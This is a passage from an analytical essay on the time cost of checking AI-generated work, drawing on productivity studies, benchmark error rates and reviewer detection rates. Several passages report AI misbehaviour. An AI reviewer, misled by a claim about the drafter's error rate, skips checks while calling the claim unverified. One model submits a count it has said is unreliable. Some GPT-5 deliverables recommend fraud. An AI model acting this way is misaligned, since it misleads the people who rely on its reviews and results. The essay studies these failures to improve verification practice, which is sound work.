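The win rate is the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's deliverable to the professional's. For GPT-5 it was 39 percent, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. That makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as without AI. If she keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, she needs (4.5 + 109) / 0.39 = 291 minutes on average, which makes her 1.39 times as fast.

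| Model | Win rate | Speed with no review | Speed with one draft, redone by hand if it fails | Speed with new drafts until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

GPT-4o is the fastest of the four models if nobody reads its work, but an expert who reviews its drafts takes longer than she would working by hand. She spends time reviewing every draft but saves time only when the draft passes. A model therefore saves time only if its win rate is higher than the time to produce and review a draft divided by the time to do the task by hand. With GPT-5's running time, that threshold is 28 percent, and review time accounts for almost all of it.

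These models are now old. A newer one changes the win rate and the running time in the formula, but not the 109 minutes of review. If the running time stays at 4.5 minutes, an expert who tries one draft is 1.5 times as fast with a win rate of 60 percent, 2.1 times with 80 percent, 2.6 times with 90 percent and 3.56 times with 100 percent. Lijo points out that even a perfect model that answers instantly can't make her more than 404/109, or about 3.7, times as fast if someone reviews every output. Review accounts for 30 percent of the expert's expected time with GPT-5 and would account for 71 percent with a win rate of 90 percent. At that point, making the draft easier to review helps more than making it better. If review took half as long, an expert using a model with a 100 percent win rate would be 6.8 times as fast instead of 3.56.

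The 1.12 for GPT-5 is probably too low, because the formula treats every draft that doesn't win as useless. Lijo therefore gives a range of 1.12 to 3.56, depending on how much work fixing the losing drafts takes. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If an expert redid only that 29 percent of the losing drafts, her expected time would be about 185 minutes and she would be 2.2 times as fast.

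The formula also assumes that 109 minutes of review catches every unacceptable draft. About 3 percent of GPT-5's failures were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their time savings don't account for the consequences of such mistakes.

### Programmers who check as they go

In GDPval, checking is a separate stage after a finished draft. In practice, people often write part of the work themselves, ask for help with the rest, and check in between. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recorded programmers working this way. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 developers 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers chose at random whether to allow AI on each task. When they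 allowed it, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

In an experiment, developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected to take 24 percent less time, and afterward they still believed AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

In screen recordings of 44 tasks done with AI, developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, so this is about 11 percent of the time the work would have taken without it. This is a low estimate of the time spent checking. The researchers counted testing and debugging separately, though some of that must have been checking AI code. The developers also wrote much of the code themselves and accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Seventy-five percent said they read every line of AI-generated code.

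They also spent time on code they later threw away. One developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then reverted all the changes and solved it without AI. Someone who asks colleagues how long they spend checking the AI analyses they use will miss the time spent on analyses they discarded.

The 19 percent figure is less precise than it sounds. Lijo reanalysed METR's data and found that it is an average of proportional changes, in which a short task counts as much as a long one. In total hours, the developers took 24 percent longer with AI. Because developers did each task either with AI or without it, the data can't show what share of tasks AI sped up. Lijo calculates that it could be anywhere from 3 to 82 percent. Developers also spent longer fixing their code after a colleague reviewed it when they had used AI (14.9 minutes, against 9.7 without), but the difference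 could easily be due to chance.

AI tools have improved a great deal since then and probably save more time now. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new developers the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

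METR considers these results unreliable. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, and METR thinks the real speedup is probably larger. Some developers also had trouble saying how long a task took, because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. The same problem will affect any attempt to time an analyst who is running three analyses at once.

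### Less effort feels like less time

METR's developers misjudged their own speed even after weeks of experience. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied where such mistakes come from, using 24 short tasks such as naming ten Olympic medalists or editing a text. Of their 1,237 participants, all American adults, 401 predicted how long the tasks would take and 836 did them, either alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window.

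Participants accurately predicted how long the tasks would take without AI, with an average error of 2.5 seconds that was indistinguishable from zero. With AI, the tasks took 57.8 seconds longer than predicted. Participants had expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task. It saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks but made no difference overall. Participants who said they dislike having to think expected larger savings. Those who used AI often predicted no better than those who didn't.

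AI did make the work feel easier, lowering ratings of effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. The drop in effort was statistically significant for 15 of the 24 tasks, but the drop in time was significant for only three. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake the saving in effort for a saving in time. They didn't test that explanation directly, but it also fits METR's results. If it is right, an analyst who estimates the time for an AI-assisted analysis by how hard the work feels will allow too little, and she will probably cut the checking because it comes last.

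GPT-4o took only about three seconds to answer, so participants split nearly all of their time roughly equally between writing prompts and reading and dealing with replies. Prompting took 33 seconds longer than dealing with the reply when people had to process or summarize information, but on a logic problem, dealing with the reply took 114 seconds longer than prompting. GPT-4o's answers to the logic problem tended to be long and hard to follow, and one participant complained that the explanation was "getting a bit abstruse" and asked for a simpler one.

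People who did the logic problem with AI took 111 seconds longer than people who did it alone, although others had predicted that AI would save more than two minutes. If the problem takes less than five minutes alone, as the study's tasks were meant to, a rough estimate from these differences is that dealing with the reply took at least 87 percent as long as solving the problem from scratch. That includes writing the final answer, so reading and judging the reply took somewhat less time.

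Yu and colleagues removed wrong and careless answers before comparing times, so their figures leave out anyone who saved time by accepting a wrong reply.

### Counting the errors along with the minutes

Those people would have looked the most productive in a study that only timed them. This is the central argument of Lijo's *Counting the Bandages*. The title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once, but one morning lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

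Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI model to write a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. She finishes 28 minutes sooner but sends out two wrong figures. Whoever finds them will have to spend time dealing with them, so it isn't yet clear whether she saved any time overall.

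Lijo therefore wants studies to report two numbers. One is the share of working time that AI saves, measured until the person hands over the finished work. The other is the increase in the share of finished work that contains an error, as judged by someone who doesn't know which pieces involved AI. Dividing the minutes saved per task by that increase gives the number of minutes each additional error would have to waste to cancel out the time saved. For the consultants who used GPT-4, Lijo calculated 47 minutes.

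This approach is useful because the people running the study don't have to decide how bad an error is. A reader who knows how much harm an error would do in her own work can compare that with the break-even figure. But she also needs an audit of the finished work, which most studies of time saved don't include. GDPval, for instance, measures how good the drafts are but not how many errors remain after an expert has reviewed them.

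In Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, understating the drafts' error rate as 3 percent saved checking time but let wrong figures through. The time saved would have outweighed the missed errors only if each error counted as a loss of less than about 95 minutes, but the reviewer's instructions counted each as a loss of 600 minutes.

The errors got through because the reviewer didn't look up the lines that contained them. It made the correction all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, and all 16 errors it missed across the experiment's three conditions were in lines it never looked up. In one condition, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this didn't solve the problem. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3 percent figure unverified but checked nothing.

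In another part of the experiment, checking was a waste of time. Lijo had a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, draft briefs for a larger one, Sonnet 5.5, to review, and compared this with having Sonnet write the briefs alone. Sonnet checked every line of 20 drafts and correctly found no errors. Drafting and reviewing took 3.2 times as long as Sonnet working alone and cost 2.2 times as much. Haiku wrote 140 briefs in total without an error of its own, which gives 95 percent confidence that its error rate was below 2.1 percent. Checking would have been worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5 percent, so the review was unnecessary, but nobody could have known that without auditing the briefs first.

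### What people remember about their hours

Surveys are much cheaper than experiments, and they can cover work that nobody has timed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported smaller gains in the value of their work, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times depending on how the question was worded. One version asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's.

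The sample is a weak basis for generalizing. METR found participants through public directories, social media and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded. METR paid most participants and warns that their answers may be too high. Its own employees, who know about the earlier experiment, reported smaller gains than any other group.

Hours spent checking are hard to measure accurately with a survey, because respondents have to add up many short interruptions and decide what counts as checking. Someone who reruns a query with a different filter could call it checking the AI's work or doing her own. Hours saved are even harder to estimate, because respondents have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. The sponsor may also benefit from a particular result. A company that sells verification software benefits from a high figure for checking,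 and a company that sells AI assistants benefits from a high figure for savings.

Recall errors matter more when one recalled figure is subtracted from another. Suppose an analyst says that AI saves her five hours a week and that she spends four hours checking its output. She appears to gain an hour, but if AI really saves her only three hours, she loses one. Errors of this size are plausible, since the developers in METR's study misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. Surveys can still show whether people find checking burdensome, but a small net gain or loss calculated from recalled hours means very little.

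### When there is more work than reviewers can check

Software companies record who changed what and who reviewed it, so researchers can see what happens when AI increases output faster than the time available for checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer asked developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

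By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median change had also grown, from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. If the shares and the total number of pull requests are measured from the same starting point, the number of pull requests with no written comment from a human reviewer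 roughly quadrupled.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence that lighter review did little harm. Automated review may have caught many of the errors that people used to catch. But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault, and an error in a data analysis can go unnoticed for months. A flat reversal rate would therefore be less reassuring for data analysis.

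*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a review bottleneck across 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Programmers became more productive, but the gain didn't fully turn into more finished software. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) report that the extra load can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, which fits the silent approvals that He and colleagues counted.

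None of this gives a ratio of checking time to the time spent doing the work. He and colleagues found that pull requests took about 12 percent longer to get from the first human review to a final decision after a developer started using AI. But that is elapsed time, including nights and weekends, so it is a poor measure of how long a reviewer spent reading.

### The range of ratios

Few measurements allow an estimate of how long checking takes compared with doing the work, and they are very different from one another. Huang and colleagues' figures for the radiologist in the previous section provide another estimate.

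| Work | Checking time as a share of doing time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source programming (Becker and colleagues) | About 11% | Leaves out testing, and developers wrote much of the code themselves |
| Tasks from 44 occupations (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 27%, or 19% with the longer estimate of doing time | Graders ranked deliverables, and professionals recalled the doing time |
| Chest X-rays (Huang and colleagues) | 62% | One radiologist, with an adjusted checking time |
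| A short logic problem (Yu and colleagues) | At least 87% | Inferred from average differences, and includes writing the answer |

None of these figures measures data analysis specifically. GDPval comes closest because some of its tasks involve spreadsheets, but its 109 minutes is an average across tasks ranging from slide decks to customer support. The ratios also mean little unless we know how many errors the checking found. The radiologist's checking, for instance, caught only an estimated 9 percent of the AI system's errors.

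For the analyst with the revenue chart, the difference between these ratios could change the decision. Suppose again that the AI system is wrong 10 percent of the time, that a missed error wastes 40 hours, and that a full check catches 90 percent of errors. If the full check takes 27 percent as long as the four-hour analysis, she can expect to spend an average of 1.84 hours on checking and errors, compared with 2.53 hours for the 20-minute check. If it takes 62 percent as long, the average rises to 3.24 hours and the 20-minute check is better. The two are equal when a full check takes about 44 percent as long as the analysis, or a little under 1 hour 50 minutes. She would learn more about whether her full checks take longer than that by timing two or three of them on her own analyses than from any of the averages in the table.

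## How likely the analysis is wrong and what a check would catch

The revenue example assumed that the AI system is wrong 10 percent of the time and that a 20-minute check catches half of the errors. Both assumptions affect the decision as much as the time a check takes, but they are harder to test because errors that nobody finds are never recorded. The best systems' error rates on published benchmarks, the obvious place to start, range from 3 to 65 percent.

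### Error rates on current benchmarks

The lowest error rates come from text-to-SQL benchmarks, in which an AI system turns a question into a query and a program compares the query's result with an answer key. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* uses business databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. When it came out, the best system correctly answered 23.8 percent of the questions in its Snowflake version. In September 2026 the best score was 96.7 percent, according to *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026). On BIRD, an older benchmark with smaller databases, the top system scored 82.4 percent, compared with 93.0 percent for people.

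Argo-Bench is much harder. It simulates a food delivery company in New York with 81 million orders and gives the AI system a database of 235 tables. The 210 tasks include forecasting costs, rebuilding dashboards and banning fraudulent accounts. Because the researchers built the simulation, they know the true answers. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored at least 95 out of 100 on only 34.8 percent of the tasks.

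Other tests fall in between. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 33 questions about a fictional company, and their accuracy ranged from 42.4 to 76.8 percent. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions using data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. In the study by Yan and colleagues described earlier, 41.8 percent of the answers DS-STAR delivered had silent errors, compared with 28.1 percent of those from the new agent.

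| Test | What counts as wrong | Error rate of the best system |
|---|---|---|
| Spider 2.0, Snowflake version | The result differs from the answer key | 3.3% |
| BIRD | The result differs from the answer key | 17.6% |
| Fictional company (Gruenbaum and colleagues) | The answer differs from one computed from the company's records | 23.2% |
| Eurostat questions (Necula) | No valid output, or a wrong dataset, filter, shape, value or unit | 23.3% |
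| Three data-science benchmarks (Yan and colleagues) | The delivered answer looks normal but is wrong | 28.1% |
| Delivery company (Tomitsuka and colleagues) | The task scores below 95 out of 100 | 65.2% |

Some of these apparent errors come from faults in the benchmarks. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had SQL experts audit the examples behind two of the scores. They found faults in 52.8 percent of a 498-question subset of BIRD and in 62.8 percent of the 121 Spider questions with public reference queries. These figures include ambiguous questions, so the answer key isn't wrong in every case. One BIRD answer key that is wrong includes kindergarten pupils in a question about grades 1 to 12. After the team corrected 100 BIRD questions, the score of one system, CHESS, rose from 62 to 81 percent, which halved its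 apparent error rate.

XLANG Lab updated Spider's reference queries after the audit copied them, so the audit's 62.8 percent figure may not apply to the version used for the current top score. If many of the faults remain, a system can reach 96.7 percent only by reproducing them.

The instructions also affect the score. In an earlier version of the Eurostat test, Necula didn't tell the model how to label rankings or units, so the grading program marked correct figures as wrong. This lowered the score in one setup by 23.4 percentage points.

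### Why the rate will differ on other data

The analyst can't use any row of the table as her own error rate, because her company's database may be messier than the test data or much simpler. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, on databases of three sizes. Of the queries that ran, 87.4 percent returned the expected rows when the database had 10 tables, 74.9 percent when it had about 50, and 68.7 percent when it had about 170. The larger databases also had more cryptic column names and fewer documented links between tables, so size alone may not explain the drop.

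Even the Argo-Bench database is tidier than most. It has no outdated tables that overlap with current ones and no conflicting figures across tables. The consultants who helped design it called this the biggest difference from their customers' systems. Tomitsuka and colleagues say the benchmark compares AI systems and does not estimate how well they would do on a real company's data.

The chance of an error also depends on what the analyst asks. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 90.0 points out of 100 on Argo-Bench's finance tasks but 35.3 on its forecasts. An analyst who mostly asks for quarterly revenue should expect fewer errors than the overall figure suggests.

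An analysis can also go wrong because the AI system doesn't know enough about the business. In one group of Argo-Bench tasks, the system had to cut $9.6 million from the bonuses that a company pays its couriers. GPT-6 Astra carefully estimated where bonuses bought the fewest hours of work and cut them there. But the company pays bonuses to avoid paying higher surge rates, and the plan lost $86,281, whereas an equal cut everywhere would have saved $400,000. When the researchers told the system what the bonuses were for and that the company had randomly withheld some of them, the average score across models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7. Written guidance made a similar difference on Anthropic's own analytics questions, as described earlier.

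Benchmarks also count errors that may not matter to the person using the result. Argo-Bench grades forecasts against a reference forecast. With a stricter reference, the average grade for one set of forecasts fell from 84.7 to 6.0, although their median error was 1.57 percent, which would be good enough for many budgets. Mishra and colleagues point out that benchmarks can miss errors too, because a faulty query sometimes returns the right rows by luck.

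The benchmarks are more useful for showing what kind of error to expect. One Argo-Bench task is to work out whether discount offers paid off for members and non-members. A member whose card is declined keeps the benefits for seven days and then loses them, but the contract stays on the books for weeks. Twenty-four failing runs took membership from the contract dates, which is the same kind of mistake as choosing the wrong definition of "customer" in the revenue analysis. Seven of these runs had every other figure right to within a few dollars. The three runs that passed used the billing history and compared the result with the orders that had received a member benefit.

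### Estimating the rate from past checks

The analyst can learn more from her own records. Suppose she has fully checked k analyses and found no errors. If the true error rate is p and her checks catch everything, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)^k. The highest error rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a clean record is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

or roughly 3/k. For 20 clean checks this gives 14 percent. In other words, she can say with 95 percent confidence only that the AI system is wrong less than 14 percent of the time.

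If her checks catch only a share d of errors, each check finds one with probability p × d. The formula then gives an upper limit for p × d, which she has to divide by d to get the limit for p. If her checks catch half of errors, 20 clean checks are consistent with an error rate of up to 28 percent.

| Clean checks in a row | Checks catch every error | Checks catch half | Checks catch one in ten |
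|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% | no limit |
| 20 | 14% | 28% | no limit |
| 50 | 5.8% | 12% | 58% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 30% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.9% |

"No limit" is literal, because even if the AI system were wrong every time and her checks caught one error in ten, she would have a 12 percent chance of 20 clean checks in a row.

If she finds errors, she can estimate the error rate by dividing the number of errors by the number of checks, then by the share of errors the checks catch. Two errors in 20 full checks suggest an error rate of 10 percent, with a 95 percent upper limit of 28 percent. If the checks catch only half of errors, the estimate is 20 percent and the upper limit is 57 percent.

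The upper limit is the right number for someone who wants to promise that a system is safe to use unchecked, but it is too pessimistic for the break-even rule, which needs an average estimate. Laplace's rule of succession provides a simple one. It starts by treating every error rate as equally likely and estimates the rate as (errors + 1) / (checks + 2). After 20 full checks that find no errors, the estimate is 1/22, or about 4.5 percent. If the checks catch half of errors, the same reasoning gives about 9 percent.

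In the revenue example, where an undetected error wastes 40 hours, the 20-minute check is worth doing if the error rate is above 1.9 percent, so the analyst should keep doing it after 20 clean checks. Laplace's estimate of the error rate falls below 1.9 percent after a little over 50 clean full checks, and the 95 percent upper limit does after about 160. Someone with good reason to expect a low error rate from the start would need fewer clean checks before stopping.

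These calculations work only if she picks the analyses to check at random. She will overestimate the error rate if she checks the ones that look odd, and underestimate it if she checks the simple ones because they are quick. Past checks are also weaker evidence about a new model, database or kind of question. She needs to record what each check involved and whether it found an error.

To estimate the detection rate, she can fully redo a few analyses that passed her usual check, or ask a colleague to plant errors in some of them. Lijo notes that planted errors can make detection look better than it is. In his experiment, an AI reviewer caught a wrong figure 89 percent of the time when it belonged to another company and so appeared twice in the draft, but caught other kinds of wrong figure only 44 to 67 percent of the time.

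The AI system's confidence is a poor substitute for such records. On Argo-Bench, models gave ranges that should have contained the true value 80 percent of the time, but only 44.8 percent of the ranges did. In a task about how often couriers' phones report their location, GPT-6 Astra found that the database held only some of the reports, wrote that its count didn't establish the true number, and submitted the count anyway.

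### Why the tool looks better than it is

Most people don't keep such records and instead judge an AI system by the mistakes they remember. That makes the system look better than it is, because people rarely discover the errors in work they didn't check.

Suppose the analyst uses 100 AI-generated analyses, 10 of which are wrong. She gives a random 20 of them the 20-minute check. On average, two of the 20 are wrong, and she finds one. The other nine wrong analyses go out, and she learns of one when somebody notices a strange number. She has now seen two errors in 100 analyses, so she may well conclude that the system is wrong 2 percent of the time.

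That belief does a lot of harm if she acts on it. In the earlier model, the best checking time is 58 minutes at an error rate of 10 percent and 12 minutes at 2 percent. If she cuts her checking accordingly, she will find even fewer errors and trust the system more.

She wrongly divided by all 100 analyses. Her 20 checks found one error, and since such checks catch half of errors, this suggests an error rate of 10 percent, though one error is very little evidence and the true rate could be as high as 43 percent. This calculation should exclude the error that came back to her, because errors that surface without a check are usually conspicuous. Someone will notice if West's revenue is ten times too high, but people may never question a plausible figure based on the wrong definition of a customer.

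Running the same question again can mislead in a similar way. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examined coding agents that tried to fix each software problem several times. When an agent misread a problem, its wrong fixes were nearly identical from run to run. Using a different model helps only partly, because at least three of the four models went wrong on seven tasks, although only one did on another 16. If data analysis works the same way, getting $1,200 per customer in West three times shows that the system reads the question the same way each time, but that reading may be wrong.

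### What people catch when they look for errors

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu's study of marketing and sales professionals mentioned earlier, gave participants better reasons to be careful than most people have at work. Besides reading the repeated warnings about mistakes, they first had to restate the AI's method in their own words. They earned $8, and the three who did best got another $6.

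The first survey had 10 participants and eight tasks, all based on 27 weeks of marketing and sales data for a hypothetical television company. The tasks included choosing a model to predict sales, explaining sudden sales peaks, and working out how discounts affect sales. Participants didn't see the code, so the study covers only flaws in the approach.

No flaw was reported by all 10 participants, and some serious ones went unnoticed. Most didn't notice that the explanation of the sales peaks ignored holidays, even though the effect of holidays on sales is basic marketing knowledge. The participants were better at spotting mistakes in what the AI had done than at noticing what it had left out.

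In a second survey, Virk and Liu gave 18 new participants the same tasks with the explanations laid out as separate steps. Half of the explanations also listed two alternatives for each step, and nine people saw each version of a task. The layout clearly helped participants notice one flaw. The task was to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tested only $1,000. Eight of the nine participants who saw only the steps noticed this, compared with five of 10 in the first survey. Of the nine who also saw alternatives, only four noticed it.

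These numbers are too small to show that the layout works. If it made no difference, a gap as large as the one between eight of nine and five of 10 would still occur about one time in seven. The second survey also used newly generated explanations, which may have been easier or harder to judge. On four of the other tasks, participants found the most flaws when they did see alternatives, so the best presentation is still unclear. The more reliable result is that warnings, money and a direct request to find mistakes were not enough.

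Specialists do somewhat better. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, finding 29 percent of two-point errors, 41 percent of three-point errors and 55 percent of four-point errors. Reviewing video ratings is very different from checking a query, but false alarms matter in any review. If 10 of 100 analyses are wrong, a reviewer with these rates would raise about four justified objections and nine unjustified ones.

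Experts don't always agree on what counts as an error, either. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), people with PhD-level statistical training judged whether 40 AI-generated analyses contained major errors of method, with three reviewers per analysis. Their agreement was 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The detection rate for errors of method therefore depends partly on who does the review, though reviewers are less likely to disagree about a mistake such as counting an order twice.

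AI reviewers have some of the same weaknesses. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Seven errors went undetected by all the systems, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Virk and Liu's participants had trouble with omissions too, probably for the same reason, which is that a reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. In the revenue analysis, a missing filter for cancelled orders is an omission of this kind. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system that caught many errors may also have objected to much that was correct.

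### Why a successful run is weak evidence

The check people report most often is also one of the weakest. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 506 accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who program. Each person described one recent task and how they decided whether the AI's output was acceptable.

| What researchers reported doing | Share of accounts |
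|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting its output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a chart it produced | 16.2% |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% |
| Using automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asking a colleague to review it | 2.0% |

About half of the accounts mentioned only one kind of check. Some of the checking was probably better than the table suggests, because people may leave out steps they take for granted, and O'Brien and colleagues counted vague phrases such as "I tested it" as running the code. For tasks that involved preparing data, only 26 of 121 accounts mentioned running the code and no other check. One respondent ran the code on two small files they had made with obvious right answers, which is a much stronger check than seeing whether the code crashes. Another admitted that they read less of the code and relied more on running it as a project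 got longer and more complicated.

A successful run rules out crashes but not silent errors, so it can be weak evidence that the answer is right. In the Eurostat experiment, when Claude Sonnet 5 had one attempt and no description of the data, 27.8 percent of its answers were right. Among the programs that ran, the figure was only 35.2 percent.

In another setup, Necula gave the model a description of the data and let it repair programs that failed. All 90 programs then ran, but 21 gave wrong results without an error, so a successful run did not help distinguish right programs from wrong ones. Data tools that fix their own crashes work more like this second setup.

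Necula also gave the model the same number of attempts without telling it what had gone wrong. The model got just as many answers right, 69 of 90, so the error messages themselves didn't help.

O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between how confident people were in their evaluation of the AI's output and which checks they reported, or how many. People who trusted the AI tool or their own ability to do the task were more confident. A colleague who says she is sure the analysis is right may therefore be basing that more on her trust in the tool than on her checks.

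### Whether longer review catches more

The model in the earlier section assumed that each further 20 minutes catches half of the remaining errors, but there is little evidence for that or any other particular curve. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 32 percent of the errors with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine, in tests of 25 faulty drafts for each limit. After the first lookup, the next two added an average of 8 percentage points each, and the last six added an average of almost 9 each.

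The first lookup helped the most, and each later one added a much smaller, roughly equal amount. The reviewer started with figures that looked suspicious, so its first pick was the incorrect figure about twice as often as a random pick would have been. After that, it was mostly working through the list. This was a small experiment with an AI reviewer and a short list of figures, where looking up every line was bound to expose the error. A person who spends another hour reading a query may still miss the error.

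There is less evidence about human reviewers. In Virk and Liu's second survey, some participants recognized that an alternative was better than what the AI had done and others didn't, and the time they spent on a task didn't explain the difference. Extra time may still help, because participants chose how long to spend, and those who found a task confusing may have spent longer on it. But the result fits the idea that time helps only a reviewer who knows what to look for. Neither *EduPanel*, which involved experts, nor O'Brien and colleagues' survey of researchers varied the length of the review, so they can't settle the question.

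Adding a different reviewer may catch more errors than a longer review by the same one. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 errors alone, but all the systems together caught 93 because they missed different ones. For the revenue analysis, further checking probably adds little once the analyst has checked everything that struck her as odd and compared the totals.

### What a weak check costs

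If an AI system is wrong 10 percent of the time and a check catches half of the errors, an analysis that passes still has a 5.3 percent chance of being wrong. With a check that catches 90 percent, the chance falls to 1.1 percent. With one that catches only 10 percent, it is 9.1 percent, which is hardly better than before. The general formula, with error rate p and detection rate d, is

chance of error after a clean check = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

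A weak check can also take more time than it saves. In the revenue example, a 20-minute check that catches 10 percent of errors saves an average of 22 minutes, for a net gain of 2 minutes. If the check catches only 5 percent, it saves an average of 11 minutes.

The greater danger of a cursory check is that somebody relies on it. Suppose 10 percent of AI-generated analyses are wrong, and the analyst's manager normally spends 20 minutes on each one and catches half of the errors, so that 5 percent of the analyses that reach a decision are wrong. The analyst now starts glancing over the charts first, which catches one error in ten, and tells her manager that she has checked the analyses. If the manager stops checking as a result, the share that are wrong rises to 9 percent.

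## Choosing which checks to run when time is short

The 20-minute check in the revenue example has so far been a single block that catches half of the errors. In practice the analyst would spend those 20 minutes on several smaller checks, and some of them are worth far more per minute than others. To find out which, she lists the checks she could run and makes two estimates for each: how many minutes it takes, and in what share of analyses it would catch an error that the earlier checks missed. Then

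loss avoided per minute = share of analyses × saving per error caught / minutes

She runs the checks from the highest figure to the lowest and stops when the next one would save less time than it takes.

Catching an error saves 36 hours, or 2,160 minutes, once she has subtracted the four hours it takes to redo the analysis. Suppose her estimates are these:

| Check | Minutes | Analyses in which it catches an error | Average loss avoided | Loss avoided per minute |
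|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciling total revenue with the ledger | 3 | 2.5% | 54 minutes | 18 |
| Counting rows before and after each join | 5 | 1.5% | 32 minutes | 6.5 |
| Recomputing one region | 12 | 1% | 22 minutes | 1.8 |
| The rest of a full check | 190 | 4% | 86 minutes | 0.45 |

She should run the first three checks and stop. Together they take 20 minutes and catch an error in 5 percent of analyses, which is half of the 10 percent that are wrong. The rest of the full check would take another 190 minutes and save only 86 minutes.

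The percentages are guesses, but most could be far off without changing the decision. Reconciling saves more time than it takes even if it catches an error in only one analysis in 700. After the first three checks, only 5 percent of analyses are still wrong, so even if another 190 minutes of checking exposed every remaining error, it would save only 108 minutes on average.

It matters more that she counts only what each check adds. Reconciling to the ledger and checking row counts can both expose double-counted orders, so she counts those errors only for the check she runs first. If she can't reconcile because finance hasn't closed the quarter, the row counts might catch an error in 2.5 percent of analyses instead of 1.5 percent, which would make them worth 10.8 minutes for each minute spent checking.

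She should also break up large checks, because one part may save more time per minute spent than the check as a whole. The rest of the full check includes finding out how the company defines a customer, which may take only a five-minute call to finance. If wrong definitions account for one of the four percentage points, the call saves 22 minutes on average, or 4.3 per minute spent, and should come third. The other 185 minutes of checking then save only 0.35 minutes each, even less than before.

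### What a deadline changes

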